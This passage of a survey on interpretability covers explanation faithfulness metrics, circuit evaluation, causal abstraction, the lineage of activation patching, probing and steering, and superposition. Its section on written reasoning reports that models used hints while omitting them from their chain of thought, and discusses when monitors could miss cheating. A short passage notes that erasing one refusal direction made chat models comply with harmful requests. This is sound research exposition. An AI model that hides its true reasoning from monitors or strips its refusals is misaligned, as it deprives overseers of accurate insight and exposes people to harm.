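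- They gave the shares from the recurrent model to a simpler network that sees each word on its own. For diabetes, this network scored 0.404 with equal shares, 0.699 with shares it learned itself and 0.753 with the borrowed ones.
- They trained a complete second model to copy the first one's predictions while attending as differently as possible. This worked to some extent. On film reviews, one such model scored 0.906, no worse than the original, with clearly different attention. But shares from models trained this way were mostly poor guides for the simpler network. On film reviews it scored 0.700 with them, worse than the 0.863 it got with equal shares.

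The experiment with the simpler network is ingenious, and it shows that the shares contain useful information about which words matter for the task. But I don't read it as a test of faithfulness in the strict sense, because another network's success with the shares doesn't establish how the original model used them.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that their results should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the one true explanation, and Jain and Wallace conceded that a prediction may have several good explanations. The remaining question was whether an explanation has to be the only one. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought it didn't, so attention could still count as an explanation. People who find several circuits for one behaviour now face the same question.

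Later tests depended less on whether an explanation was unique. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes how Serrano and Smith removed words in order of importance until the model changed its decision. Ranking words by attention multiplied by its gradient worked better than ranking them by attention alone. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that mechanistic researchers still use attention patterns much like saliency maps, though they more often support them with causal evidence.

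### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark based on the idea of removing words. In its seven datasets, people have marked rationales, the words or sentences that support the right answer. Models have to select rationales too, and the benchmark scores these separately for plausibility and faithfulness.

To measure plausibility, one compares the tokens a model selects with those a person selects. If the model selects 6 tokens, the person selects 8, and 5 tokens appear in both selections, the overlap is 5 out of 9 distinct tokens, or 0.56, which counts as a match because it exceeds 0.5.

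For faithfulness, one runs the model again on parts of the text. If *m* is the probability the model gives to its original prediction, *x* the full text and *r* the rationale, then:

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*)

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

Suppose a model scores a film review 0.90 for "positive" when given the full text, 0.80 when given only the rationale, and 0.30 when given everything except the rationale.

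sufficiency = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10

comprehensiveness = 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60

Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is better, because it means the rationale alone almost reproduces the prediction. A high comprehensiveness score means the model was much less confident without the rationale.

A rationale that consists of the entire review gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0, so it only makes sense to compare rationales of similar length. Comprehensiveness can be too low when a review repeats a point. For example, if the critic praises the acting twice and the rationale includes only one passage, removing it may barely change the model's prediction, even if the model used both. Both scores also depend on how the model handles fragments of text that it was never trained on.

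Some models are designed to avoid the problem of fragments. One part selects words, and another part makes the prediction from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard the selected words as a faithful explanation by construction, while Jacovi and Goldberg warn against trusting any model's built-in interpretability without testing it. We know which words the second part received, but not what it did with them or why the first part chose them.

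### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang and colleagues applied similar ideas to the inside of a model. They proposed three criteria for their circuit in GPT-2 small, using *F*, the average gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. They measured *F*(*C*) by ablating everything in the whole model *M* outside the circuit *C*.

- Faithfulness means that the circuit performs about as well as the model, so |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small. Their circuit came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the gap.
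- Completeness means that the circuit also behaves like the model when both are damaged. For every set *K* of components in the circuit, |*F*(*M* without *K*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)| should be small.
- Minimality means that the circuit has no passengers. For each component there should be some set *K* such that, once *K* is gone, removing that component as well makes a large difference.

A circuit can be faithful but incomplete. A smaller circuit without the backup heads matched the model's performance slightly better than the full circuit did, but it couldn't recover as the model did when Wang and colleagues ablated the main name movers.

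Completeness is hard to establish because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, subsets based on the heads' roles, and a search for the worst case. The search found subsets for which the model and the circuit behaved very differently, so the circuit doesn't fully meet their own standard.

### One circuit, two scores

A difference of 0.46 is small when the model scores 3.56, but would be large if it scored 0.5. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues therefore used a normalised score:

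faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

Here *m*(∅) is the score of the empty circuit, with every component ablated. The result is 1 if the circuit does as well as the model and 0 if it does no better than the empty circuit.

The score depends on what one puts in place of the ablated activations. Suppose the model scores 4.0, and researchers test the same circuit once with average activations and once with activations from another input:

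| | Averages | Another input |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Circuit | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Empty circuit | 1.0 | 0 |
| Difference from the model | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Normalised faithfulness | (3.5 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 0.83 | (2.5 − 0) / (4.0 − 0) = 0.625 |
| Circuit divided by model | 0.875 | 0.625 |

The last row follows the sufficiency score that Barez and colleagues recommend, which doesn't subtract the empty circuit's score. The averages must still contain some information about the answer here, since the empty circuit scores 1.0 with them. The circuit therefore has to contribute less in that test.

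In *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller and colleagues (2024) found the same sensitivity in published circuits, including the one for indirect object identification. Scores changed considerably with the replacement value and with whether they ablated whole components or the connections between them. They concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit, and that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. The choice between black and white pixels in deletion tests raises much the same problem.

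So 0.83 and 0.625 can both be correct, but comparing the 0.83 with a 0.7 that another paper obtained with the harsher ablation would be misleading.

### A benchmark for circuits

Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried to make such comparisons fair with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). It fixes the models, the tasks and the ablation, which replaces activations with those from a contrasting input. One part compares methods for finding circuits. Because a larger circuit can easily score higher, each method must produce circuits of many sizes, from a tiny fraction of the model's connections to all of them.

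The benchmark then combines the normalised scores in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of scores, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. To see the difference, suppose a method's circuits score 0.4, 1.2 and 1.0 at three sizes, and take simple averages instead of areas:

performance ratio = (0.4 + 1.2 + 1.0) / 3 ≈ 0.87

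distance = (0.6 + 0.2 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.27

The score of 1.2 improves the first number and worsens the second. A circuit can outperform the full model by leaving out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. That is desirable if the goal is to find what drives good performance, but not if it is to reproduce what the model does.

Variants of edge attribution patching and methods that learn which connections to keep did best in the original comparison. In a shared task at BlackboxNLP later in 2025, three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits and improved on those results, partly by combining several methods. The scores are comparable because they use the same ablation, but that ablation may not suit every purpose.

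Barez and colleagues report that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour and are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. They also warn that normalised scores can become huge when the full model and the baseline perform almost equally, because the denominator is then close to zero.

### The same test under different names

Many of these measures correspond across traditions, though their names often hide it:

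| What researchers check | For input words | For circuits |
|---|---|---|
| The selected part is enough | Sufficiency (DeYoung and colleagues) | Faithfulness (Wang and colleagues; Marks and colleagues); sufficiency (Barez and colleagues) |
| Removing the selected part does damage | Comprehensiveness (DeYoung and colleagues); deletion tests | Completeness (Marks and colleagues); necessity (Barez and colleagues) |
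| Importance scores match measured effects | Rank correlation (Jain and Wallace) | Attribution faithfulness (Barez and colleagues) |
| The part reacts to damage as the model does | No standard test | Completeness (Wang and colleagues) |
| Every piece of the part matters | No standard test | Minimality (Wang and colleagues) |
| Importance scores add up to the output | Completeness (integrated gradients) | No standard test |

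The meaning of "completeness" varies the most between papers. Marks and colleagues use it for the performance that remains after ablating only the circuit, so a low value is good. Barez and colleagues use it for how much of the behaviour an explanation covers, and one of their measures has the same form as the score that Marks and colleagues call faithfulness.

Integrated gradients, an input attribution method, moves gradually from a baseline, such as an empty text, to the actual input and averages the gradients along the way. Completeness here requires the scores of all inputs to add up to the output for the actual input minus the output for the baseline. For "not good", we can write the sentiment model as 2*g* − 4*gn*, where *g* and *n* are 1 if "good" and "not" are present and 0 otherwise. As both rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient for *g* is 2 − 4*n*, which averages 0, and the gradient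 for *n* is −4*g*, which averages −2.

0 + (−2) = −2 = score of "not good" − score of the empty text

The explanation is complete in this sense, but it gives "good" no credit, as with Shapley values. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) likewise observes that integrated gradients satisfies completeness but does poorly on ROAR at finding the pixels that contribute most.

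### Matching the steps as well as the answer

Researchers can misunderstand what a circuit computes even if it passes all the tests of sufficiency and necessity. Those tests show that the right components are in the circuit, but provide little evidence about the algorithm it implements. Causal abstraction tests the algorithm more directly.

Suppose researchers think that a network adds three numbers by first computing the subtotal of the first two. They run it on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6. They then take the activations that supposedly store the subtotal in the second run, which should be 9, and put them into the first run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12. This is an interchange intervention, and the accuracy is the share of such swaps that have the predicted result:

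interchange-intervention accuracy = swaps with the predicted output / all swaps

A network that passes 85 of 100 swaps has an accuracy of 0.85. A network that starts by adding the last two numbers would still get every sum right, but it would fail most of these swaps. In causal scrubbing, a related method, researchers instead swap activations between inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, such as 1 + 2 and 0 + 3, and check whether the behaviour stays the same.

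Interchange-intervention accuracy can also be high when the network doesn't implement the algorithm. Researchers have to find the activations that store the subtotal, often by training a mapping from the activations to the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that a sufficiently flexible mapping can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network. They reached 100% accuracy on indirect object identification with language models whose weights were still random. These models can't do the task, so the mapping must have supplied the algorithm. High accuracy is therefore convincing only when the mapping is simple. This is a concern for the BlackboxNLP shared task, where nonlinear mappings were among the improvements.

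Ayonrinde and Jaburi want the definition of faithfulness to include how well an explanation's intermediate steps match the model's. They use "behavioural faithfulness" to mean that an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, and cite Wang and colleagues for this use. An explanation has "explanatory faithfulness" to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts closely match the model's activations at each layer, for inputs of a given kind. If two networks compute XOR differently, the same explanation could be behaviourally faithful to both, but it could not be explanatorily faithful to both.

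This is probably closest to what most people mean by "faithful", but it is hard to measure. The step "remove any name that occurs twice" doesn't predict the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream, so someone has to translate it into activations, and the translation can go wrong just as a flexible mapping can. A faithful explanation also isn't automatically a good one, since a full copy of the network would match perfectly and explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require a good explanation to compress what it explains.

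### Written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. This text reads like an explanation of the answer and is usually plausible, but it may still be unfaithful because it may leave out factors that determined the answer.

In tests that resemble deletion, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. If it didn't, the model probably hadn't needed the written reasoning. But even a model that depends on its written reasoning could leave something important out of it.

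Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, which suggests it had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Further training with reinforcement learning made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

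The researchers can tell what the model left out because they added the hint themselves. But the experiment can't detect other omissions, since it only tests for what they added. A model that mentions the hint may also misrepresent how much it mattered.

A model's reasoning can be useful for oversight even when it isn't fully faithful. Monitorability is how well a person or another model can detect a behaviour of interest, such as cheating on a test, by reading the reasoning. It depends on the reader and the behaviour, whereas faithfulness concerns the relation between the text and the computation. Reasoning that gives a partly invented account of why a model is cheating could still reveal the cheating. Faithful reasoning could also be written in a shorthand that no monitor understands.

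Using a hint that states the answer takes almost no reasoning, so a model can do it without mentioning the hint. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made the hints harder to use in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When models had to do a complicated calculation to use a hint, the calculation almost always appeared in their written reasoning. A monitor would therefore be more likely to miss something simple, like deference to a professor, than a plan that takes many steps of reasoning.

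## Were activation patching, probing and steering new methods?

NLP researchers have complained that people in mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering their methods. Several different things can give that impression:

- Renaming: researchers use a known method under a new name.
- Independent rediscovery: researchers arrive at a known method without building on the work that first reported it.
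- Extension: researchers start from a known method and add to it or change it.
- Resemblance: two methods look alike but do different things.

Only independent rediscovery supports the complaint in its strict form. Telling these cases apart requires comparing what the researchers did and then checking whom they cited. Citations are imperfect evidence, since people sometimes cite work they barely used and forget to cite work they know well.

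### Activation patching

Many people credit activation patching, which swaps activations between two runs of a model, to a 2022 paper by Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide to the field does too. The guide listed activation patching as mechanistic interpretability, but not ROME, the model-editing method from the same paper.

Two years earlier, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, had studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the relative change:

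total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To find out which parts of the model this effect passes through, they borrowed causal mediation analysis from research on cause and effect. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their health. Aspirin is then a mediator of the drug's effect. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators. They left "nurse" in the sentence but gave a neuron the value it would have had with "man":

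indirect effect = (ratio with "nurse" and the neuron's value from "man") / (ratio with "nurse") − 1

This method is activation patching, although it wasn't called that. For attention heads, it replaced the attention shares rather than the heads' outputs. In GPT-2 small, replacing the shares of 10 heads had as much effect as replacing those of all 144.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, swapped activations to test whether BERT follows a particular algorithm. If children are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. Without the "not", the inference only works in the other direction. The algorithm first works out how the two nouns are related, then reverses the relation if the sentences contain "not". They took the activation that supposedly stores the relation in one example, put it into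 another example and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. They called this an interchange intervention and ran about 7 million of them, one for each pair of examples. The largest group they found in which BERT followed the algorithm had 98 of the 2,678 examples.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts cited Vig and colleagues but asked a different question. Vig and colleagues measured how much a component matters, while Geiger, Richardson and Potts used interchange interventions to test predictions about what a particular swap should do.

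In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), the question was where a larger version of GPT-2 stores facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. The method, causal tracing, has three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the normal prompt and predicts "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, random noise in the embeddings of "Space Needle" usually spoils the prediction.
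3. In the restored run, the noise stays but one activation gets its clean value back.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points.

Meng and colleagues openly extended an existing method. They wrote that they were using causal mediation analysis, cited Vig and colleagues for showing that it suits neural networks, and kept the terms "total effect" and "indirect effect". Yonatan Belinkov was an author of both papers. Meng and colleagues added the corruption by noise and found that MLPs in the middle layers play a large role while the model processes the end of the subject's name. They also used this result to choose which weights to edit to change a fact.

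The similarity is easy to miss because researchers report the results differently. Suppose the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching. A common way to normalise the result is:

share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 75%

Vig and colleagues used a ratio of probabilities, which equals *e* to the power of the logit gap. With their formulas, the same experiment gives:

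indirect effect = *e*² / *e*⁻¹ − 1 = *e*³ − 1 ≈ 19.1

total effect = *e*³ / *e*⁻¹ − 1 = *e*⁴ − 1 ≈ 53.6

The indirect effect is only 36% of the total effect. Meng and colleagues subtracted probabilities instead. If the two answers are the only possible ones, the probability of the right answer is 0.27 in the corrupted run, 0.88 after patching and 0.95 in the clean run, so patching recovers about 90% of the lost probability. The same swap can therefore be reported as 36%, 75% or 90%, depending on how the effect is measured.

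Meng and colleagues gave proper credit, so the misattribution comes from people who cited them later. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) still describes activation patching as a technique from the mechanistic interpretability literature. Joshi and colleagues credit Vig and colleagues. Nanda's later paper with Heimersheim, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), acknowledges the connection by listing causal mediation analysis and interchange intervention among the technique's other names.

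Researchers continue to extend activation patching. *Weight Patching* (2026) moves activations from a specialised model into the base model while both run on the same prompt, which shows where the information that matters for a behaviour takes effect. It also patches weights to find out which parameters that information comes from.

### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Geiger, Richardson and Potts acknowledged in 2020 that interchange interventions still lacked a formal basis. In 2021, Geiger, Lu and colleagues provided one in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They took it, with citations, from a theory of causal abstraction that Chalupka, Rubenstein, Beckers, Halpern and others had developed since 2016. NLP researchers had therefore imported this idea, as they had mediation analysis.

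The version they used divides the network's activations into groups and assigns one to each variable of the simple causal model. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if every intervention on one of its variables has a matching intervention on the corresponding group. The network in the earlier example supposedly adds three numbers by first computing a subtotal of two. A probe might find the third number in the activations that store the subtotal, even if the network never uses it there. Interchange interventions can show that the network uses only the subtotal from that location.

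Geiger, Lu and colleagues tested this on a BERT model and an LSTM judging inferences with words like "every" and "no". BERT got 88% right and partly followed the structure of a logical algorithm, while the LSTM got 46% right and did not follow it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) turned the test into a method for training a network to have the causal structure of a chosen algorithm.

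In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, a forum post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a similar-looking test in which the swaps should leave the behaviour unchanged. The researchers applied it to a small language model that continues repeated patterns and to a model that checks whether parentheses are balanced.

The difference is easiest to see when the network adds 1, 2 and 3:

| | Interchange intervention | Causal scrubbing |
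|---|---|---|
| New subtotal comes from | 4 + 5 | 0 + 3 |
| Predicted output | 9 + 3 = 12 | 3 + 3 = 6, as before |
| Parts the hypothesis calls irrelevant | Left alone | Replaced with activations from random inputs |

Swaps that should leave the answer unchanged predate causal scrubbing. Geiger, Richardson and Potts had checked that BERT's answer stayed the same when they exchanged two activations that supposedly stored the same relation. Causal scrubbing also replaces all the supposedly irrelevant parts, which is new and exposes hypotheses that leave out something the network needs. However, it omits the swaps that should change the answer. A hypothesis that treats no two inputs as equivalent passes automatically, because it doesn't allow any real exchanges.

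The Redwood post did not cite Geiger's group. In the comments on another forum post, which accused AI safety researchers of reinventing existing work, a reader suggested that causal scrubbing might be one more example. One of the Redwood authors replied that they had known Geiger's work well before writing the post and thought theirs was importantly different. They had apparently forgotten to cite it, and hoped to correct this in a forthcoming paper.

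If that is right, causal scrubbing was not an independent rediscovery. The reply doesn't explain what the important difference is, but the procedures differ enough to call causal scrubbing an extension. Still, readers could not have learned about the earlier work from the original post. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger and his co-authors later brought activation patching, causal scrubbing and steering into a single framework, and treated causal mediation as an abstraction with only three variables.

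### Steering and concept erasure

Researchers often compute a steering vector *v* from two sets of prompts, as with Sonnet 4.5, and then add a multiple of it to an activation *h*:

*v* = average activation on the first set − average activation on the second set

new activation = *h* + α · *v*

The number α sets the strength. Steering looks much like the word arithmetic with "king" and "queen", and Saphra and Wiegreffe see a clear influence from it. But Mikolov and colleagues only compared finished word embeddings. With steering, the later layers have to process an activation that the model did not produce, and the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the output will make sense.

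NLP researchers were already changing language models' activations as the models ran in 2018. Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe to predict from an LSTM's activations whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. They then used the probe's gradients to adjust those activations so that they retained this information. According to Geiger, Richardson and Potts, this improved the model's subject–verb agreement. Unlike a steering vector, the adjustment depended on the sentence.

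Subramani and colleagues (2022) came closer and already used the name "steering vectors". They searched for a vector that makes a language model produce a chosen sentence when added to its activations. They also showed that arithmetic with such vectors can change the sentiment of a text. Turner and colleagues (2023), who worked in the alignment community, extended this approach by replacing the search with a subtraction, which takes much less computation. They subtracted the activations of one prompt from those of another, such as "Hate" from "Love", and explicitly contrasted this with earlier work that had learned the vectors.

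Concept erasure, another older technique from NLP, removes a direction from the activations instead of adding one. If *v* has length 1, the simplest version is:

new activation = *h* − (*h* · *v*) · *v*

If *v* = (0, 1), steering with α = −2 turns the activations (3, 4) and (3, 1) into (3, 2) and (3, −1), which are as far apart as before. Erasure turns both into (3, 0), so no probe can tell them apart. Erasure is therefore better for testing whether a model needs some information, as Elazar and colleagues did with part-of-speech information in BERT. Steering is more useful for pushing a model towards a behaviour.

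Arditi and colleagues (2024) used both operations, which already existed, to study refusal in chat models. Erasing a single direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The new finding was that one direction has so much control over a safety behaviour.

The best-known complaint about this line of work concerns representation engineering, the name Zou and colleagues (2023) gave to a programme for reading and controlling concepts such as honesty in a model's activations. In a public post that year, Belinkov welcomed the work as important but wrote that it "fails to engage with a large body of work on these topics" from the previous five years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the missing work included direct precedents and better baselines.

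Zou and colleagues cited research on word embeddings and linear probes, so they didn't present their ideas as having no predecessors, but a few citations don't answer Belinkov's complaint about a lack of engagement with earlier work. The missing baselines are probably the more serious problem, because without them readers can't tell whether the new methods work better than the old ones. Representation engineering looks like an extension of known methods under a new name, although Zou and colleagues may have reached some steps independently.

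The names are still changing. *PatchBench* (2026) uses "activation patching methods" for a group that includes AlphaSteer and AdaSteer, whose names suggest steering. A search for "activation patching" may now turn up work quite different from what Vig and colleagues did.

### Probes and the logit lens

Probing is the clearest case of a method that mechanistic interpretability researchers took from others, and they mostly kept its name. Saphra and Wiegreffe record that in 2023 the NLP researcher Jacob Andreas joked online that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". NLP researchers had already taken the method further by then. According to Barez and colleagues, Dalvi and colleagues used the weights of trained probes in 2019 to find individual neurons that had learned a concept.

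One method that did get a new name is contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues (2022) developed to find out whether a model represents a statement as true. An ordinary probe needs labelled examples. Burns and colleagues instead turned each question into a pair of statements, one that answers yes and one that answers no. They trained a classifier on the activations so that the probabilities *p* and *q* it gives to the two statements add up to about 1 and are not both close to 0.5:

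loss = (*p* + *q* − 1)² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)²

For *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.2, the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. If the classifier outputs 0.5 for both, the loss is 0 + 0.5² = 0.25.

A critic within the AI safety community objected that the paper hardly discussed the literature on probing, and that other researchers had already trained probes without labels. But Burns and colleagues called their classifier a probe, so they clearly knew it was a form of probing. Their contribution was to replace labels with the constraint that yes and no can't both be the right answer to a question, so this too extended an existing method.

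The logit lens is harder to classify. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced it in 2020. The logit lens applies GPT-2's final conversion to logits after an earlier layer:

logits after layer *n* = final matrix · (rescaled residual stream after layer *n*)

Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, and the final matrix has the weights (1, 1) for "Mary" and (2, 0) for "John". If we ignore the rescaling, a stream of (3, 1) after layer 6 gives "Mary" a logit of 4 and "John" a logit of 6. If the stream is (3, 5) after layer 12, the logits are 8 and 6, so the leading answer has switched from "John" to "Mary" somewhere between the two layers.

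Like a probe, the logit lens reads information from a model's activations without changing them. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for people without technical training, contrasts it with activation patching for this reason. Unlike a probe, the logit lens uses only the model's own weights, and it shows which next token the model ranks highest at a given layer.

The idea of following an answer through the layers is older than the logit lens. Alain and Bengio trained a probe on each layer of an image classifier to predict the image's class, and saw the classes become easier to separate from layer to layer. Saphra and Wiegreffe present the logit lens as an example of probes that reflect the model's own processing. However, the NLP paper they cite for such designs, by Pimentel and colleagues, dates from 2022, two years after the logit lens blog post, so it can't be an earlier version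 of the same method. Earlier probes had a similar purpose, but the logit lens was more than a renamed probe because it used the model's own output weights.

Later lenses moved closer to probing again. Early layers don't necessarily represent information in a form that the final matrix can read, so the logit lens can give misleading results there. The tuned lens addresses this with a small learned transformation for each layer:

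logits after layer *n* = final matrix · (*A*ₙ · residual stream after layer *n* + *b*ₙ)

Training adjusts *A*ₙ and *b*ₙ to make the result match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This is very similar to Alain and Bengio's method, except that the target is the model's own output instead of the correct label.

Barez and colleagues also cover the Jacobian lens of 2026, which they describe as a way to decode "computational dispositions". A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which measure how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. As its name implies, the lens uses the influence of activations on later computation, whereas the logit lens treats an early activation as if it were the final one. Saliency maps also use derivatives, but they measure how the output depends on the pixels or words of the input.

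Other successors replace the list of tokens with a description in words. Patchscopes uses a language model to explain its own activations, and LatentQA fine-tunes a language model to describe activations. LatentQA lets users ask a question in plain language instead of training a probe for each property, but someone still has to check whether the answer is true of the activations.

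## Were superposition and sparse dictionaries new ideas?

Researchers train sparse autoencoders to recover features that a network has mixed together in superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the best-known work on the subject, Elhage and colleagues write that "Feature superposition isn't a novel idea". Many earlier ideas share the word "superposition" but not the calculation, so a small example makes it easier to judge what the paper added.

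### Three features in two dimensions

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the problem with colours. Suppose a layer has two dimensions but needs three features, for red, green and blue. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

red = (1, 0)

green = (−0.5, 0.87)

blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads each feature by projecting the activation on its direction. A ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, then cleans up the readings:

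| Features that are on | Red reads | Green reads | Blue reads | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red at 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green at 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Red at 1, green at 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| All three at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly. When two equally strong features are active, each is recovered at half strength. If one is weaker, it can vanish, and if all three are active at equal strength, they cancel out.

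The layer could instead give red and green a dimension each and ignore blue. To compare the two schemes, suppose that each feature is either 0 or 1 and is on with probability *p*, independently of the others. Without any biases, the average squared errors are:

ignoring blue: *p*

sharing: 3*p*²(1 − *p*) · 0.5 + *p*³ · 3 = 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³

If each feature is on half the time, sharing gives a slightly higher error than not sharing (0.56 compared with 0.50). If each is on 1% of the time, sharing gives an error of about 0.00015 compared with 0.01, which is 66 times lower. Superposition therefore reduces error when features are rarely on together.

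Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn to do this without anyone choosing the directions. They trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were always active, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, meaning mostly zero, it stored more than two, with some interference between them. A network without the ReLU never stored more than two, because it cannot remove false readings like the −0.5 for green. They also showed that a network can calculate with features in superposition, at least for a function as simple as the absolute value.

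### Older uses of the same idea, or the same word

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart described part of this trade-off in their 1986 chapter on distributed representations. In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many concepts. They showed that units with broad, overlapping ranges can locate a feature more precisely than the same number of units with narrow ranges. They also warned that this works only if the features are sparse, because otherwise the pattern becomes ambiguous. Their argument is very close to the one about red and green, but it concerns how a code could work, not what a network learns at different levels of sparsity.

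In 1990, Paul Smolensky used sums of vectors to store symbolic structures, such as who gave something to whom. His tensor products multiply a vector for each word (the filler) by a vector for its role, and add the results:

structure = filler₁ ⊗ role₁ + filler₂ ⊗ role₂

Multiplying the structure by a role's vector retrieves its filler. If the two role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the filler comes back intact. If they are 120 degrees apart, it comes back with −0.5 times the other filler mixed in. This is the same interference as in the colour example. However, Smolensky was designing a representation, whereas Elhage and colleagues wanted to know when training produces one.

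The philosopher Tim van Gelder chose the word "superposition" in 1991, after surveying what people meant by "distributed". He concluded that the core of the idea was using the same resources to represent several things at once. This is broader than what Elhage and colleagues later meant by the word. Suppose two neurons represent one feature as (0.71, 0.71) and another as (0.71, −0.71). Van Gelder would count the features as superposed because both neurons take part in both, but Elhage and colleagues wouldn't, because two features at right angles fit into two dimensions without interfering.

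Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, separates two ideas that the older term "distributed representation" covers. His example comes from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, who in 1989 compared ways to represent coloured shapes. Four shapes and four colours can be represented with eight neurons, one for each shape and one for each colour. Olah calls this composition. In superposition, each of the 16 coloured shapes instead has its own on/off pattern over just four neurons, since 2⁴ = 16. But if a red triangle is 0011 and a blue square is 0101, showing both might produce 0111, which already stands for something else. Olah does not claim novelty and asks readers to tell him of earlier work.

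Composition raises a different problem, which Christoph von der Malsburg called the "superposition catastrophe" in the 1980s. If neurons for "red", "blue", "triangle" and "square" are all active, the scene could contain either a red triangle and a blue square or a blue triangle and a red square. This ambiguity can arise even when every feature has its own neuron, so it is not superposition in the later sense. Elhage and colleagues mention it in a footnote as the binding problem, its more common name, and say their work doesn't address it.

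Compressed sensing is a closer precedent. In the mid-2000s, Candès, Tao, Donoho and others worked out when a sparse signal can be recovered from fewer measurements than it has entries. In the colour example, if at most two colours can be on at once, each point in the plane comes from only one mixture. An algorithm that searches for this mixture can recover red and green at full strength, whereas the single ReLU layer outputs 0.5 for each. Elhage and colleagues describe their networks as solving a similar problem with weaker methods. The networks also have to learn the directions, and can leave out unimportant features.

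Mathematicians also knew how far apart such directions can be. A bound that Ivanitskiy and colleagues trace to Rankin in 1955 and Welch in 1974 applies to *n* directions in *d* dimensions:

largest overlap ≥ √((*n* − *d*) / (*d*(*n* − 1)))

For three directions in two dimensions this gives 0.5, so no arrangement is better than the triangle. For 1,000 directions in 100 dimensions it gives only about 0.09, which is why superposition looks much more promising in large networks.

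*Toy Models of Superposition* acknowledges compressed sensing at length and uses Thorpe's example to discuss distributed codes. It doesn't discuss Smolensky, van Gelder or von der Malsburg by name. The revised version mentions vector symbolic architectures, the family of models that includes tensor products. Elhage and colleagues added further connections after readers pointed them out.

The most important addition is a paper by Arora and colleagues, first released in 2016, which proposed that the embedding of a word with several meanings is a superposition of vectors for those meanings. For "tie", the main components are close to words about clothing and competition records. An earlier version of *Toy Models of Superposition* didn't cite this paper and traced the hypothesis to studies of polysemantic neurons in vision models. The revised version calls Arora and colleagues' paper the earliest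 reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that the authors know of.

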